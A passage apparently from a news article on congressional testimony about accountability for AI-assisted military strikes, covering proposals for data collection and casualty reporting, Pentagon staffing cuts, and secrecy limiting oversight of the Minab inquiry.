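Witnesses also wanted the Pentagon to look for errors across many strikes. Feldstein proposed collecting data on whether AI-assisted systems had identified the intended targets. Klasing proposed that the Pentagon's annual report to Congress on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved, which current law doesn't specifically require. The Pentagon may lack the staff for this work. In May 2026 its inspector general found that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost personnel and the funding for its data platform, and that the senior committee in charge had stopped meeting.

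Secrecy limits who can use the records. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the commission that information about military AI often comes from journalists and whistleblowers instead of the government. An army has good reasons to hide its sources and methods from an enemy, but a congressional committee could read the files without publishing them. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the Minab report within 30 days of its completion, but the 30 days start only when the Pentagon declares the inquiry finished.
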